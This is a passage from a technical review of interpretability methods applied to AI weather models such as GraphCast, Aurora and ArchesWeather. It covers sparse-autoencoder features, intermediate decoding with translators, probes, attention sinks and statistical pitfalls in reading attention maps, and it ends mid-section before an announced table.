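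In *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used features to improve Baguan, a global model from Alibaba. They trained an SAE with 15,360 features on the model's 18th layer and looked for the features whose adjustment would most reduce typhoon forecast errors. They then added a small trainable correction that applies only where one of these features is active. Across three ocean basins, this lowered the average error in typhoon central pressure from 94.0 to 86.5 Pa.

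Using randomly chosen features to switch the correction on gave an error of 93.9 Pa, almost the same as with no correction. The choice of features therefore appears to matter, though random features may be inactive in most typhoons, which would leave the correction off. Choosing the features that differ most between typhoons and other weather gave 88.1 Pa. The full method gave 84.8 to 87.8 Pa over three random seeds, so any reasonable way of recognising a typhoon seems to provide most of the benefit.

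The physical names given to learned features are doubtful. Ren and colleagues had a language model name the features from their locations, typical weather and effects. A feature called "Polar Vortex Edge Filamentation" was active in 62% of typhoon cases, compared with 50% for "Tropical Cyclone Barotropic Core". Typhoons occur far from the polar vortex, so either the name is wrong or the count includes activity elsewhere on the globe. An F1 score against labelled events, as was used for GraphCast, would be better evidence of what a feature represents than a plausible name.

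### Connecting features to heads

GraphCast can't be used to test whether features or heads are the better unit, because it has no attention heads. Cheon's dictionary covers a transformer, but it is built on the residual stream, where the contributions of individual heads can't be told apart. Kissane and colleagues' method for language models links features to heads by training the SAE on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the matrix $W_O$ mixes them.

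In a layer of AIFS-SUBS, with eight heads of presumably 128 numbers each, a feature's direction would be a vector of 1,024 numbers that divides into eight slices, one per head. If $d_k$ is the slice for head $k$, that head's share of the feature is

$$h_k = \frac{\lVert d_k \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_j \rVert} .$$

If a feature's direction has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads, and zero for the rest, 57% of the feature belongs to the first head and 43% to the second. A head with large shares of unrelated features has several roles. When several heads have large shares of the same feature, they carry it jointly.

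The same SAE can also show where a feature's information came from. With the attention weights held fixed, each patch's contribution to the feature's activation (before the ReLU) is

$$c_j = \sum_k A^{(k)}_{ij}\,\big(x_j W_V^{(k)}\big)\cdot w_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the slice of the feature's encoder weights for head $k$. In the Ireland example, a feature that reads the head's first number would give a map with nearly everything on the Atlantic. One that reads the second would give a different map, with half on the north and nothing on the Atlantic. Such maps identify what moved as well as where it came from, but not why the head chose those sources.

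In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues judged about 80% of the features they sampled to be interpretable. Replacing the real head outputs with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, depending on the layer. The equivalent check for a forecasting model would be to measure how much this replacement increases the six-hour forecast error.

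With a dictionary like this, a direct comparison would be fairly simple. A researcher could take one transformer and one set of labelled cyclones, find the best head and the best feature using some of the years, and compare their F1 scores on the others. Removing each in turn would then show which affects cyclones more selectively. MacMillan and Ouellette mention that later models in GraphCast's line use attention to pass messages between mesh points, so the comparison could be run on a close relative of GraphCast, the source of most of the evidence on features.

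## How does the forecast take shape from layer to layer?

An attention head can pass on only what earlier layers have left in the tokens. For example, a head in layer ten can pass on humidity information only if the tokens still contain it. The head adds its output to the forecast already in the residual stream, so if earlier layers have nearly settled the large-scale flow, the head is probably adjusting details, whatever its attention map looks like.

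A researcher can see the unfinished forecast by stopping the network early, for example after the fourth block, and sending the tokens straight to the model's own decoder. The decoder turns them into maps of wind, temperature and pressure, as it would after a full run. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) applies this method after every block of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, a smaller transformer with a 1.5-degree grid and a 24-hour forecast. In Aurora and ArchesWeather, both transformers, a block consists of an attention layer and the small per-token network that follows it. The method therefore shows their combined effect and can't isolate the contribution of a single head.

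### Translators

Decoding early tokens directly works badly because the decoder was trained only on the final ones. The blocks' additions to the stream have a nonzero average, so early tokens lack an offset that the final tokens contain. The network may also store the same quantity along different directions at different depths. Language models have the same problem. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that direct decoding of two language models often just returned the input word in more than half of the layers.

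Their remedy was to train a translator for each layer. If $x_k$ is a token after block $k$, the translator estimates what the token will be at the end of the network:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{final}} = x_k T_k + b_k .$$

The matrix $T_k$ corrects for the change of directions and the vector $b_k$ adds the missing offset. Beylich and colleagues trained their translators on forecasts from 2020 to minimise the squared difference between the translated tokens and the real final tokens. Each translator is the same everywhere on the globe. Aurora's U-Net needs up to three translators in sequence, with the model's own token-splitting steps between them.

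The 48 test forecasts also come from 2020, so most of them were probably in the translators' training set. This matters little because a GraphCast translator has about 263,000 adjustable numbers and was trained on about 48 million tokens, far too many to memorise. The decoded forecasts had a much lower loss with translators than without them, at every depth in all three models.

### A forecast before the first block

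Most surprisingly, even with all the blocks skipped, the encoder's output, once translated and decoded, was a better forecast than persistence, which assumes that the weather doesn't change. The table gives this early forecast's mean squared error as a share of persistence's, for most variables. The correlations compare the change it predicts with the change in the full forecast.

| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
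|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the full model | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Forecast step | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Error with no blocks | 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Correlation, height of the 500 hPa surface | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correlation, temperature at 2 m | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

GraphCast's advantage in temperature may come from its inputs, which include incoming sunlight. The early forecasts of the 500 hPa surface contained the large waves of the middle latitudes, shifted downstream of the last observed changes. Information can't pass between distant places without the blocks.

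A little algebra makes this less mysterious. Take a wave that moves at a steady speed, and let $\varphi$ be the angle by which it advances in one time step. At any fixed place, the departure $y$ from the average satisfies

$$y_{t+1} = 2\cos(\varphi)\,y_t - y_{t-1} .$$

The last two values of the wave at a single place therefore determine the next one exactly. A wave 4,000 km long that travels at 10 metres per second covers 216 km in six hours, so $\varphi$ is 0.34 radians and the forecast is 1.89 times the present value minus the previous one. All three models receive two successive states as input.

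This formula is linear, so the translator could apply it without the encoder. Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder produce a forecast together, but the trained translator sits between them. To separate the encoder's contribution from the translator's, one could fit a linear map from the raw input at each patch to the model's final tokens. If decoding the result gave an equally good forecast, the encoder would be contributing little. Another useful comparison would be to train translators for a network with random weights, like the control that MacMillan and Ouellette used for learned features.

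### Large scales settle first

From there, every block lowered the loss except Aurora's sixth, which raised it slightly in every run. Skip connections carry that block's output directly to the end of the network, so the block may be preparing tokens for later use even though this makes the immediate forecast worse. In all three models, the loss fell fastest at the start of a stage, which is a series of blocks at one resolution.

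Forecasts of the different variables improved in a similar order across the models. Surface pressure and 500 hPa height forecasts were already good in the early layers, while humidity forecasts improved most in the late layers. A search for humidity heads might therefore start in the late layers, although an early head could gather humidity information that only later layers turn into a forecast.

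Beylich and colleagues also subtracted each decoded forecast from the next to isolate what each block had changed. Over Europe and the North Atlantic, GraphCast's first blocks changed the height of the 500 hPa surface by up to about 31 m in smooth, broad patterns, and late blocks by about 4 m in finer ones. To measure the scale, they computed the power $P(\ell)$ of each change at every wavenumber $\ell$, roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, and took the average wavenumber:

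$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,P(\ell)}{\sum_\ell P(\ell)} .$$

The table gives this average for the first and last changes, with the approximate wavelength (40,000 km divided by $\bar{\ell}$) in brackets.

| Variable | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500 hPa surface | 13 to 71 (3,100 to 560 km) | 27 to 107 (1,500 to 370 km) | 12 to 25 (3,300 to 1,600 km) |
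| West–east wind at 10 m | 50 to 69 (800 to 580 km) | 72 to 357 (560 to 110 km) | 18 to 37 (2,200 to 1,100 km) |

GraphCast provides the best evidence about the order in which large and small features change, because it keeps the same mesh throughout. In the transformers, the architecture partly determines this order, since tokens in the coarse stages can't represent small features. In Aurora, for example, the changes from layer to layer jumped back to larger scales when the model entered its coarsest stage.

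The changes also contained noise that reflects the network's structure. In Aurora it was a fine checkerboard at the scale of single tokens, and in ArchesWeather it was a pattern of larger tiles that probably follow the attention windows. Aurora's last wind change had a wavelength of about 110 km, almost exactly the width of one token at the equator, so some of what looks like late detail could be the checkerboard.

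Translators might also create part of the large-to-small order. Training on squared error makes a translator damp whatever it can't predict. If an early quantity has a correlation of $\rho$ with its final value, the best linear estimate keeps $\rho^2$ of the variance. A large pattern with $\rho = 0.9$ keeps 81% and a small one with $\rho = 0.3$ keeps 9%, so early forecasts look smooth even if the small pattern is already present in a form the translator can't decode.

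The order probably isn't just a product of the translators, though. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and Aurora both make large-scale changes first. In workshop slides, Craig and colleagues describe measuring the scale on the internal values without decoding them, and report the same order in three versions of GraphCast.

### Physical balance

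Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow nearly parallel to lines of equal pressure because the pressure force and the Coriolis force almost cancel. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. Beylich and colleagues calculated two ratios that are low when the flow is close to balance. The first, which leaves out the tropics, is the average speed of the unbalanced part of the wind divided by that of the balanced part. The second is the average horizontal divergence (air spreading apart or coming together) divided by the average vorticity.

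For features larger than about 1,000 km, measured as half a wavelength, both ratios were 0.2 or less from the earliest layers on in GraphCast and Aurora. In ArchesWeather, the wind ratio started at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the last stage. At smaller scales, both ratios fell by about 30% through the network. The final wind ratio was close to ERA5's, but the final divergence ratio was lower.

The early balance at large scales is weaker evidence of learned physics than it seems, because geostrophic balance is a linear relation between wind and pressure, so the average of two balanced states is also balanced. A translator that produced a blurred mixture of typical final states would therefore show balance too. The improvement at small scales is stronger evidence, because the early translators presumably failed to produce balance there. It could still come from either what the blocks compute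 or better translations of later tokens.

### Can a translator add structure of its own?

Belrose and colleagues trained their translators to match the model's own output instead of the correct answer, so training doesn't reward them for learning facts that the model lacks. Beylich and colleagues used final tokens as the target, which offers similar protection. But neither choice stops a translator from computing some of what the skipped layers would have computed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, translated decoding in language models skips intermediate steps more than direct decoding does.

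Beylich and colleagues give another argument that the translators mostly undo a change of directions. They found that the covariance matrices of the internal values, which record how those values vary together, agreed much better across layers after translation. They acknowledge that a few high-variance directions can dominate this comparison. Some of the agreement also results from training every translator to reproduce the same final tokens.

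An intervention would be more convincing. Belrose and colleagues found the internal directions in their language models that most affected the decoded prediction, then removed those directions from the model itself. Removing them also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's real output. In a weather model, researchers could find a direction whose removal moves a front in the forecast decoded after block four, then check whether removing it from the model also moves the front in the final forecast.

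Another option is to restrict the translator, which would leave it less room to make its own forecast. To save memory, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, limit each translator to the identity plus a low-rank correction, which acts through only a few directions. In GPT-2 Small, a rank-64 correction came within 7% of an unrestricted translator's error at the last layer. If the large-to-small order still appeared in a weather model with a translator of rank 8 or 16, it would be easier to attribute to the blocks.

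### Probes of Aurora's encoder

A probe tests for one named quantity, whereas a translator estimates the whole final state. In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) trained logistic regressions on the encoder's output, before any backbone head had acted. They tested for land or sea, unusually high temperatures over Europe, and atmospheric instability. They measured instability with the K-index, which estimates thunderstorm potential from temperature and humidity at three pressure levels. Their data were ten internal states from 13 to 16 July 2024.

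They report accuracy ($A$), precision ($P$) and recall ($R$), but no baseline. The three scores are enough to work out the share of positive patches,

$$p = \frac{1 - A}{(1 - R) + R\,(1 - P)/P},$$

and hence the accuracy of a trivial classifier that always gives the commoner answer.

| Quantity | Positive patches (calculated) | Trivial accuracy (calculated) | Probe accuracy | Precision | Recall |
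|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 22% | 78% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Heat above the 75th percentile | 50% | 50% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Heat above the 90th percentile | 19% | 81% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Heat above the 95th percentile | 10% | 90% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| Heat above the 99th percentile | 3% | 97% | 99.0% | 89.2% | 79.5% |
| K-index threshold of 20 | 33% | 67% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
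| K-index threshold of 35 | 5% | 95% | 99.3% | 93.6% | 92.1% |

All the probes beat the trivial classifier. The heat probe's accuracy rises with the threshold, but only because always predicting "no" is correct more often when events are rarer. Its recall falls as the threshold rises, and at the 99th percentile the probe misses a fifth of the hot patches. The lowest threshold hardly counts as extreme, since half of the patches exceeded it that week.

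Richards and Balan attribute the decline to Aurora's difficulty in representing rare extremes, but the decline could just as well come from the probe. Logistic regression trained on few positive examples tends to classify doubtful cases as negative, and a larger share of positive cases are doubtful at a high threshold. If temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 °C, those above the 75th percentile exceed it by 3.6 °C on average, while those above the 99th exceed it by only 2.0 °C. The same small error in the probe's temperature estimate would then cause it to miss a larger share of positive cases at the higher threshold.

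A bigger problem is that the probed quantities are already in the input or can be computed from it. Aurora receives a land–sea mask, the temperature at 2 m, and the temperature and humidity that determine the K-index. The encoder only has to preserve this information, so it would have been surprising if the probe had failed. Training the same probe on the raw input patch would show whether the encoder makes any of these quantities easier to read.

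How the researchers divide the data also matters. For a follow-up conference abstract, *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2026) trained the land–sea probe on three-quarters of the globe and tested it on longitudes 120° to 210°. It was 99.87% accurate, with most mistakes along coasts, where one patch contains both land and sea. They don't describe a similar division for the heat probe. If they divided the patches at random, the training set could contain the same place as a test patch six hours earlier, when it was probably also hot.

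*Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026) examines a different atmospheric model more carefully. Its linear probes explain 67% to 85% of the variance in five input fields, with west–east wind the lowest and geopotential the highest. Nonlinear probes, selected without using the test years, explain at most two percentage points more, so the information is present in a simple linear form.

### Present but perhaps unused

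A successful probe shows that a quantity is present in the tokens, but not that the model uses it. The probe for the land–sea mask could still score 99.9% even if no later layer used the direction that encodes the mask. Richards and Balan go further and infer that Aurora "heavily relies" on the land–sea distinction, because each patch's score along the probe's direction has a 98% correlation with the probability that the probe assigns. For the higher K-index threshold, the correlation is 45%, and they infer that instability has limited influence.

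Neither inference holds, because both numbers come from the same probe and the calculation doesn't use Aurora's forecast. The probability is an S-shaped function of the score, so their correlation measures only how straight that curve is over the data. For a rare class, most patches lie on the flat part near zero, which lowers the correlation.

Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads requires changing the tokens. If $v$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, replacing each token $x$ with $x - (x \cdot v)\,v$ removes everything the probe could read along $v$. If Aurora uses the land–sea distinction in this form, the change should worsen its temperature forecasts mainly along coasts and over land, and by more than removing a random direction would. A feature can also matter without having physical meaning, as Gu and Last found for a GraphCast feature tied to the model's mesh.

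### Exploring GraphCast by eye

Researchers must decide what to look for before they use a probe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* presents an open-source program, built by Kirsten Tempest, Matthias Beylich and George Craig, for finding candidates to probe for. The program currently supports GraphCast, and the published examples use the small version, which has 10,242 mesh points and 512 numbers at each. The user draws a circle on a map around a weather feature. The program runs a principal component analysis on the model's internal values inside the circle, then maps the leading directions over the whole globe.

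In one of two case studies, the circle surrounded a trough of low pressure over North America in March 2016. The leading direction had negative values west of each trough and positive values to the east. Over the next 24 hours, the pattern moved with a trough south of Greenland. It reappeared, tilted the other way, at an Atlantic trough in June 2017.

At least two quantities, the north-south wind and the change in pressure over time, would produce this pattern. North of the equator, air flows southwards to the west of a trough and northwards to the east. Troughs also tend to move east, so the pressure rises behind them and falls ahead of them. The sign of such a direction is arbitrary, so either quantity fits. The program showed similar but much weaker patterns in the southern hemisphere. Checking their signs could distinguish the two quantities, because the winds around a low reverse there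 but the pressure changes don't.

The other case study placed the circle over the Sahel, where dry desert air meets moist air from the Gulf of Guinea. The leading direction resembled humidity near the ground, including a swirl over the Atlantic, but the match weakened towards 50° latitude. Several of the internal numbers that contributed most also contributed to the trough pattern. The two patterns could be physically linked, or these numbers could have several unrelated roles.

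Tempest, Beylich and Craig treat both results as hypotheses. They judged the matches by eye on a handful of dates, and they built the program for finding ideas to test quantitatively on large datasets later. Some of the activity also remained unexplained. For example, one internal number responded to troughs but was also strongly active over Africa.

They also noticed that maps of three internal numbers hardly changed between the fourth and the sixteenth step, and suggest that the network may establish large features early. But they had applied a translator to the fourth step, which is meant to make early values resemble final ones, so the translator may explain the similarity. Untranslated maps wouldn't be conclusive either, because directions can change between layers. It would help to check whether the small remaining differences predict how the later steps change the forecast.

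### Do different models compute the forecast in the same way?

The three models progress similarly from large to small scales, so they may have learned similar methods. Craig and colleagues ask whether AI weather models solve physical equations different from those in conventional forecasting programs. They propose treating each token as a particle whose position is its internal vector. Each block moves the particles a short distance, and attention or message passing lets them influence one another. Craig and colleagues hypothesise that the particles move towards the minimum of a learned quantity, which they call a free energy by analogy with thermodynamics.

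They support the claim of similarity by comparing the models' forecast errors and internal values. For the internal values, they check whether pairs of states that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Preliminary results in the workshop slides, for single locations in January 2020, show an alignment of about 0.95 between different versions of GraphCast. Between GraphCast and Aurora, alignment was about 0.8 at a tropical location and 0.5 at one in the Atlantic south of Ireland. For comparison, the slides cite values of 0.06 to 0.22 between language and vision models.

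These numbers are high for such different architectures, but the two models have far more in common than a language model and a vision model do. Both learned from ERA5 to forecast the same variables. The comparison also uses their final states, which their decoders turn into similar forecasts, so these states could align even if the models computed the forecast in quite different ways. An alignment score between each model and the raw weather data would provide a baseline, and comparing the middle layers would better test whether the models compute the forecast in similar ways.

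The free-energy hypothesis has less support. It predicts that changes shrink and move to smaller scales as the particles approach the minimum, which is roughly what happens. But Beylich and colleagues point out a simpler reason for the same behaviour. Most of the atmosphere's variability is at large scales, so correcting those first reduces the error fastest. To test the free-energy hypothesis, researchers would have to look for something that only it predicts.

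### Decoding one head's contribution

Nobody seems to have applied intermediate decoding to a single head of a weather model, but the extension is fairly simple. A researcher could first decode the tokens between the attention layer and the small network that follows it, to separate the work of the two. The heads' outputs add up, so one head's output can then be left out of the sum. If $x'$ stands for the tokens after the attention layer, $o_h$ for what head $h$ added to them and $D$ for the decoder, the head's decoded contribution is

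$$\Delta_h = D\big(x'T + b\big) - D\big((x' - o_h)\,T + b\big) .$$

Both terms need the same translator, trained on the tokens just after the attention layer. If each term had its own translator, the difference between them would include $x\,(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}})$ and could be nonzero even where the head had added nothing. The block-by-block changes that Beylich and colleagues measured contain a term of this kind.

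Training a separate translator for each head's output would be worse. Pettyjohn and colleagues describe this method for language models and note that the translators can be larger than the model. In a weather model, the translator would also learn to predict the forecast from anything in the head's output that correlates with it, such as the season. The output of a head that carried only the time of year could then decode to a plausible January map.

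AIFS would be easier to work with than Aurora, because its 16 processor layers keep the same tokens throughout and add the heads' outputs unchanged. In Aurora, the researcher would have to hold the layer's scaling factor fixed and carry the result through the token-splitting steps. Sixteen translators for AIFS's tokens of 1,024 numbers would have about 17 million trainable parameters. Neither model's decoder is linear, so the heads' contributions wouldn't add up exactly to the layer's.

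The result would be a map in physical units, which is much easier to test than an attention map. For a humidity head, a researcher could compare the map with the change expected from the wind and the humidity gradient, as in the earlier ablation example.

A decoded contribution still leaves out what later layers do with the head's output. A head that collects humidity information for a later head to use might change the decoded forecast very little, yet removing it could make the final forecast much worse. Pettyjohn and colleagues found a similar mismatch in language models, where the components that showed a behaviour most clearly were not always the best places to intervene. Comparing each head's decoded contribution with the effect of removing it would show which heads write to the forecast directly and which mainly supply other layers.

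## What can make a physical reading of a head wrong?

When a head is named after a physical process, its attention map can match the weather, and removing the head can even damage the forecast, for reasons unrelated to that process. Some misreadings arise because the atmosphere has fixed geography and smooth fields, and others because of how transformers use attention. Most of the evidence on transformers comes from language, image and biology models, so it suggests what to check in a weather model but can't show what the check will find.

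### Fixed places and seasons

Winter storms in the Northern Hemisphere mostly follow two tracks, one across the North Pacific and one across the North Atlantic. A head that always attends to the North Atlantic will therefore attend to many storms, even though it doesn't respond to them. Suppose the Atlantic track covers 5% of the map and always receives 15% of the head's attention, spread evenly within the track. Any storm inside the track then gets three times the attention it would get if the head attended equally to the whole map.

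This problem shows up when each storm is compared with attention maps from the same calendar day in other years, as in the earlier humidity example. If the storm's area still gets a threefold share of attention in those maps, the match comes from the place or the season. Season is a strong signal in Aurora's internal values.

Removing the climatology is a related control. Let $m_t$ be the attention map and $f_t$ the physical field on date $t$, and split each into its average for the time of year ($\bar m$, $\bar f$) and that day's departure ($m'_t$, $f'_t$). Averaged over the dates, the spatial covariance is then

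$$\overline{\mathrm{cov}(m_t, f_t)} = \mathrm{cov}(\bar m, \bar f) + \overline{\mathrm{cov}(m'_t, f'_t)} .$$

Comparing mismatched dates measures the first term, and only the second depends on the day's weather. Maps that show the size of the departures but ignore their sign can still mislead. Departures are larger in the storm tracks than in the tropics, so even two unrelated maps of their size would look alike. Dividing each departure by its usual size at that place prevents this.

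A fixed background can explain a lot. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. Biologists have interpreted attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other, much as a meteorologist might read attention between two places as transport. Kendiukhov compared the attention with experiments that suppressed one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed their activity. The score was the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance.

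Attention scored 0.704. A gene's variance from cell to cell scored 0.881, although it takes no account of which gene the experimenters had suppressed. Variance and two similar properties together scored 0.895, and adding attention didn't raise that score. For a supposed storm head, the equivalent baseline is a fixed map of how often storms occur at each place. If the head's attention doesn't locate today's storm better than that map does, there is no reason to call it a storm head.

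The result can also depend on which background is removed. After Kendiukhov removed the influence of the gene-level properties, attention's agreement with a database of known regulatory links fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three-quarters of the signal above chance. Another analysis in the same paper kept 97% of the signal, but it seems to have controlled only for how similarly two genes behave. Likewise, a head in a weather model might pass a test that removes the annual average but fail one that removes the average for each month and hour.

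### Smooth fields and hundreds of heads

An ordinary significance test can be badly misleading for maps. In an invented example, an attention map and a humidity field on a one-degree grid have 64,800 cells and a correlation of $r = 0.4$. The usual test computes how many standard errors this is from zero, given $n$ independent values:

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)\,\sqrt{n-3} .$$

Neighbouring grid cells have nearly the same weather, so counting every cell as independent overstates the evidence for a correlation. With $n = 64{,}800$, the $z$-score is 108, which seems to rule out chance. If the globe has only 50 effectively independent regions, each about 3,200 km across, $z$ is about 2.9. A correlation at least this far from zero in either direction occurs by chance about once in 270 tries, so about three heads in a 768-head model would reach it by chance.

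The effective number of regions depends on the smoothness of both maps. For values along a line, a common approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho_m\rho_f}{1+\rho_m\rho_f},$$

where $\rho_m$ and $\rho_f$ are the correlations between neighbouring values in the attention map and the field. Around a circle of latitude with 360 cells, values of 0.95 for both leave about 18 independent cells. If the attention map varied at random from cell to cell, all 360 would count, however smooth the humidity was.

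The simplest correction for testing many heads divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of heads, 768. With 50 regions, a head would need a correlation of about 0.52 to pass. A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the heads it selects. It accepts the $k$ smallest p-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/768$. The head with a correlation of 0.4 would pass only if at least 57 heads had correlations that strong. Both corrections must include every comparison the researcher made. Comparing 768 heads with five variables on 13 levels makes 49,920 comparisons, and about 180 would reach 0.4 by chance.

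Reshuffling the years avoids the need to estimate the number of regions. The researcher pairs each year's attention maps with another year's weather, recomputes the correlation for every head, and records the largest. Repeating this with many different pairings shows how high the best head's correlation can get when there is no real match. Reshuffling preserves each map's smoothness and geography, as well as the similarity between heads, so it accounts for most of the problems described so far.

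A head that beats chance may still be ordinary for its model. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how closely the directions that one language-model head writes to match those that a later head reads from. Depending on the model, 70–89% of the pairs differed from random alignment by more than two standard errors. That was too many for random alignment to be a useful baseline for finding unusual pairs, so Wang compared each pair with the median for pairs of the same kind. Similarly, if the typical head in a weather model has a correlation of 0.35 with temperature, a correlation of 0.40 is little reason to label one head a "temperature head".

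### Edges of patches and windows

Features on an attention map can move only in whole patches. An AtmoRep token covers about 300 km, and a hurricane travelling at 5 metres per second moves 108 km in a six-hour step. On the map, the hurricane could stay still for two or three steps and then jump 300 km. Averaging the physical field over the same patches gives it the same jumps, so the comparison is fairer.

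Attention windows can create patterns unrelated to the weather. Suppose a window is 12 tokens wide and every token divides its attention evenly between itself and its immediate neighbours inside the window. The tokens at the two ends have only one neighbour each, so the total attention received is 0.83 for each end token, 1.17 for each token next to an end, and 1 for each of the rest. In Aurora's finest layers, this would produce stripes every 12 degrees of longitude on any date, even though no head responded to the weather. The decoded ArchesWeather forecasts contained tiles that probably have a similar origin.

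Rotating the input weather around the globe can help show whether an attention pattern comes from the model's windows or from the weather. This kind of test revealed grid-locked features in GraphCast. With 12-token windows on a one-degree grid, a 12-degree rotation moves every weather system to the same position in the next window, while a 6-degree rotation changes its position within a window. The researcher also rotates the land–sea mask and other fixed inputs, then rotates the attention maps back to compare them with the originals. If a map stays the same after the 12-degree rotation but changes after the 6-degree one, it depends on the windows. If it changes after both, the head may be using absolute longitude.

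### Tokens that only collect attention

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head must assign all its attention even when no token is useful. In many trained transformers, that attention goes to a few tokens whose content hardly matters, called attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks in image transformers attract a large share of attention across very different images. They lie mostly at image boundaries and in plain background, and their internal values change little between images.

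In weather data, the closest match to plain background may be a calm stretch of subtropical ocean or the rows next to the poles. A sink near the Azores could appear as a bright spot on every map and be mistaken for attention to the high-pressure system that usually sits there. In a windowed model, a head can't attend outside its window, so each window might need its own sink. Aurora's finest layers have about 1,800 windows, and their sinks could form a regular grid of bright spots. The vertical stripes in *TopoFlow*'s attention matrix, where most patches attend to the same few others, are also consistent with sinks, but a few informative places would produce the same stripes.

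*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) notes that one can find sinks in image transformers by averaging the attention each token receives and applying a threshold. That average is the column average again, so the brightest places on a map of attention received are the first to check for sinks.

A sink can also result from how a model encodes position. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot-control model that divides camera images into a grid of cells. A few cells had unusually long position vectors (one had a length of 313, against a mean of 22) and became attention sinks, which made the attention maps unreadable. After the developers gave the model other places to put spare attention, the maps followed the bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for. Aurora also adds position vectors to its tokens, so plotting the lengths of those vectors on a globe would be an easy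 check.

One of the remedies in the robot model is a learned sink for each head. In its simplest form, this adds a number $b$ to the softmax that belongs to no place:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} .$$

In the Ireland example, with $b = 3$, the four patches together receive 58% of the attention. If all four scores drop by 4, an ordinary softmax gives the same weights as before, but with the sink the patches' total falls to 2.5%. An attention map could then show that the patches held little of use to the head. Another remedy is to add registers, blank tokens that belong to no image patch, though the survey points out that these move the sink rather than remove it. Both remedies usually require training, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar result in already trained models by editing the neurons that create the unusual tokens.

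Without retraining the model, a researcher can look for tokens with unusually long vectors. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% as outliers and tests how accurately a token's position and image patch can be recovered from its vector. The cutoff would label about 5,200 of Aurora's 259,000 tokens as outliers even if none were unusual, so the reconstruction test is more useful. If local humidity can be recovered as accurately from a bright token as from its neighbours, the token is less likely to be a sink.

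*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) argues that sink tokens can hold structured information about the whole image. A weather model could similarly use a quiet patch of ocean to store the season or the state of the global circulation. Replacing what heads read from that patch with its average would show whether the forecast depends on it. Even if it does, the information might be unrelated to the weather there.

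### Large weights on small vectors

An attention sink can receive most of a head's attention and still add very little to its output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this in the language model BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator tokens that mark the end of a paragraph, but the vectors they take from these tokens are short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. A map of the weights would therefore make separators look like a main source of information even though they contribute little.

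Vector lengths typically differed from a head's average by about 22%. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low weights in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors, so a low weight can also understate a token's contribution. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

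BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones (the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75), but its attention weights had almost no relation to how common a word was. If a forecasting network similarly shortens the vectors for ordinary weather, a map of its attention weights will overstate how much its heads take from calm regions.

Mapping the size of each contribution corrects for vector length, but it would also highlight a large contribution that never changes. If the Atlantic patch in the Ireland example had the value (3, 0) and a weight of 0.71 every day, it would dominate the map and carry no information about today's weather. Subtracting the usual contribution for that place and season before measuring the length avoids this:

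$$\left\lVert A_{ij}v_j - \overline{A_{ij}v_j} \right\rVert , \qquad v_j = x_j W_V W_O .$$

Kendiukhov found that value-weighted scores did worse than plain attention, but this result has little bearing on whether contribution maps should include the values. The scores measured how similar two genes' outputs were after each gene had collected information from all the others, not how much one gene contributed to the other.

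Parts of the layer after attention can still change the attention map. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that layer normalisation changed these maps more on average than the per-token networks did, with scores of 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2.

### Work shared among heads

The previous errors make a head look more physical than it is. But when heads have overlapping functions, removing one hardly changes the output, so a correct description of that head can look wrong.

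Wang tested this on induction, the ability of a language model to continue a repeated text by looking up what came next the first time. The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can predict only the second block, by copying the first, so the drop in prediction error between the blocks measures the gain from copying. In each model, Wang replaced the outputs of the five heads whose attention most clearly followed this lookup pattern with averages.

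The table shows the share of the gain that each removal eliminated. The "whole group" is a larger set of heads with closely matched reading and writing directions that includes most or all of the five.

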